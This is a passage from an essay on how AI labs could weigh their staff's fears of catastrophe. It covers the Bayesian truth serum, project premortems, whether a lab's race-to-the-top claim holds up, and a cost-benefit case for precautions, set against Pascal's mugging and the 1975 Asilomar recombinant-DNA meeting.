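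Real people may not reason that well, so the method needs testing on questions where researchers can detect a lie. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, mainly asked people which items on a list they recognised, including some that did not exist. People claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items when their pay depended on the truth serum. That is encouraging, but people have much less at stake in falsely claiming to know a brand name than in hiding a fear that could damage their career if they voiced it. A few dollars won't outweigh that risk, so a lab would need anonymity as well.

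The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If every disciple sincerely agrees with the guru, they can all answer honestly and still be wrong. According to *Collective Revelation*, a paper on combining expert opinions, earlier methods such as the truth serum could not simultaneously reward honesty, give better-informed people more weight, and work without a known right answer.

A later version, published by Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy in 2017, is also meant to find the right answer. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to get it wrong. "No" therefore wins more votes than people predicted, and the method correctly picks it over the majority's answer. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting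 among the subjects where Prelec's laboratory has applied this family of methods.

Choosing the answer that proves more popular than people predicted works when a minority knows something and also knows that others don't. Frightened lab staff may expect others to be calm simply because their own social circle is unusual. Their answer could then prove surprisingly popular even if they are no better informed, so the result would not show that they are right about extinction.

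### Imagining that the plan has failed

Staff may have good reasons for worry that no survey question covers. A premortem is a way to collect them. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied firefighters, described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). A leader explains a plan and then tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out, and the leader uses the reasons to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planning air campaigns. A member who had kept quiet until then said the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field, and it turned out that the developers knew of a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

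The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify correct reasons for it by 30%. Collins reports in *The premortem* that people in the 1989 experiment behind that figure produced about 30% more reasons, but that nobody assessed whether the reasons were good.

Two later studies are more useful. In 2010 Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed only its drawbacks or both its advantages and drawbacks. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced managers and engineers, 101 people in total, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams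 did a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Judges who did not know which method each team had used found more risks that were both creative and plausible in the premortem teams' lists. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based.

A premortem probably helps a team find dangers it has overlooked, but it can't show how likely they are. People told to assume a disaster will find reasons for one whether the real chance is 50% or one in a million, and either way they will become less confident of a good outcome. A lab whose staff are already frightened should also run the exercise in reverse and ask them to imagine that it is 2036, superintelligence exists and everyone is fine. If they can explain this as easily as they explained the disaster, some of them may have been too sure of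 disaster.

### Does the company make the world safer?

Lab leaders should test their own belief that their company reduces the danger at least as hard as they test their staff's fears. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says Anthropic tries to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in the same article that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

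The number of people on each side doesn't settle the matter. Nolan reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they didn't trust its leaders with such a powerful technology, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. They believed a more careful lab would help before they had seen one, so their agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic has helped. Lab leaders should also discount Adler's count of researchers, because they are his acquaintances, and ask those researchers for their arguments instead.

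Insiders' financial motives have also grown. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and nearly all of them have a financial reason to believe it should exist.

Some evidence supports the race-to-the-top argument. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published something similar that December, and Google DeepMind did the following May. But the British government was also asking the leading labs for safety policies in autumn 2023, so Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit.

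Leaders could get better evidence by making predictions. They could write down which rivals will copy Anthropic's next safeguard and by when, and how soon rivals will respond to its next model with their own, before Anthropic releases either one. If rivals match every new model within weeks and ignore most of the safeguards, Anthropic is probably speeding up the race without making it safer.

The students in the mock lawsuit became much less biased after they listed the weaknesses in their own case. A lab's leaders could do the same by holding a premortem on the company. They would imagine that it is 2036 and historians agree that the world would have been safer without the lab, then explain why. They should invite people who turned down a job there and people who resigned, since all current employees have so far chosen to stay. They should also agree beforehand on what result would make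 them change course, because a bad result will be easy to explain away later.

### When weak evidence is enough

An outsider who ends at 20% still thinks a well-informed estimate of the risk would probably not be high. But with the illustrative figures from earlier, their overall estimate of the risk of disaster has risen from about 1.1% to 2.1%, which can be enough to act on. A pilot who gets a smoke warning from the cargo hold heads for the nearest airport, even though most such warnings are false, because an unnecessary landing delays the flight by a few hours and a real fire could kill everyone on board.

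A precaution is worth taking if

risk × share of the risk it removes × harm > cost.

Suppose a measure would remove a twentieth of the risk. If the risk is 2.1%, the measure lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.1 percentage points, which for eight billion people is equivalent to saving about 8.4 million lives on average. If the risk is 1.1%, as it was before counting the insiders' testimony, the figure is about 4.4 million. The testimony nearly doubles the value of the measure, but a cheap measure was worth taking even at 1.1%. Independent evaluations, compulsory reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers probably belong in this group, if they work at all. A long worldwide ban on better models would delay new medicines and might be dangerous to enforce, so someone could reasonably support it at a risk of 10% and oppose it at 2%. The quality of the insiders' testimony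 matters a great deal for decisions like that one.

Critics can object that this reasoning would justify any alarm. In an extreme case that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if refused. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Real alarms are common too. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) observes that dire predictions have accompanied every supposedly dangerous advance. *The AI technopanic and its effects* grants that AI can pose real threats, but argues that scare tactics push policymakers towards extreme steps and crowd out reasoned debate.

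The formula does not give every alarm the same weight, because the probability has to come from evidence. The mugger would make the same threat whether or not he had magic powers, so his words have a likelihood ratio of about 1. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The harm would have been as great as in the AI case, but physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic on Earth and other bodies in space for billions of years without destroying them. That made the probability too low to justify stopping. Nobody has a comparable reason to dismiss the danger from superintelligence.

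The objection is partly right. The 2.1% depends on starting figures that nobody can verify, and someone who starts with much lower ones may reasonably reject every costly measure. Enormous stakes can also be used to argue for developing AI faster. A lab may say it must hurry because a careless rival might otherwise build superintelligence first, and that argument also combines an uncertain probability with a vast harm. Anyone who accepts this kind of argument for slowing down has to consider it for speeding up as well, and compare the evidence for each.

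Uncertainty is a reason to start with steps that people can undo and learn from. In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create dangerous new microbes, but had no reliable estimate of the risk. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards. The authorities relaxed these over the following years as the research proved safer than feared. The alarm was largely mistaken, but acting on it had only delayed the field by a few months and caused some inconvenience. A pause in AI development would be much more disruptive and would need rival companies and governments to agree, so the case for it has to be stronger than the one the biologists had.
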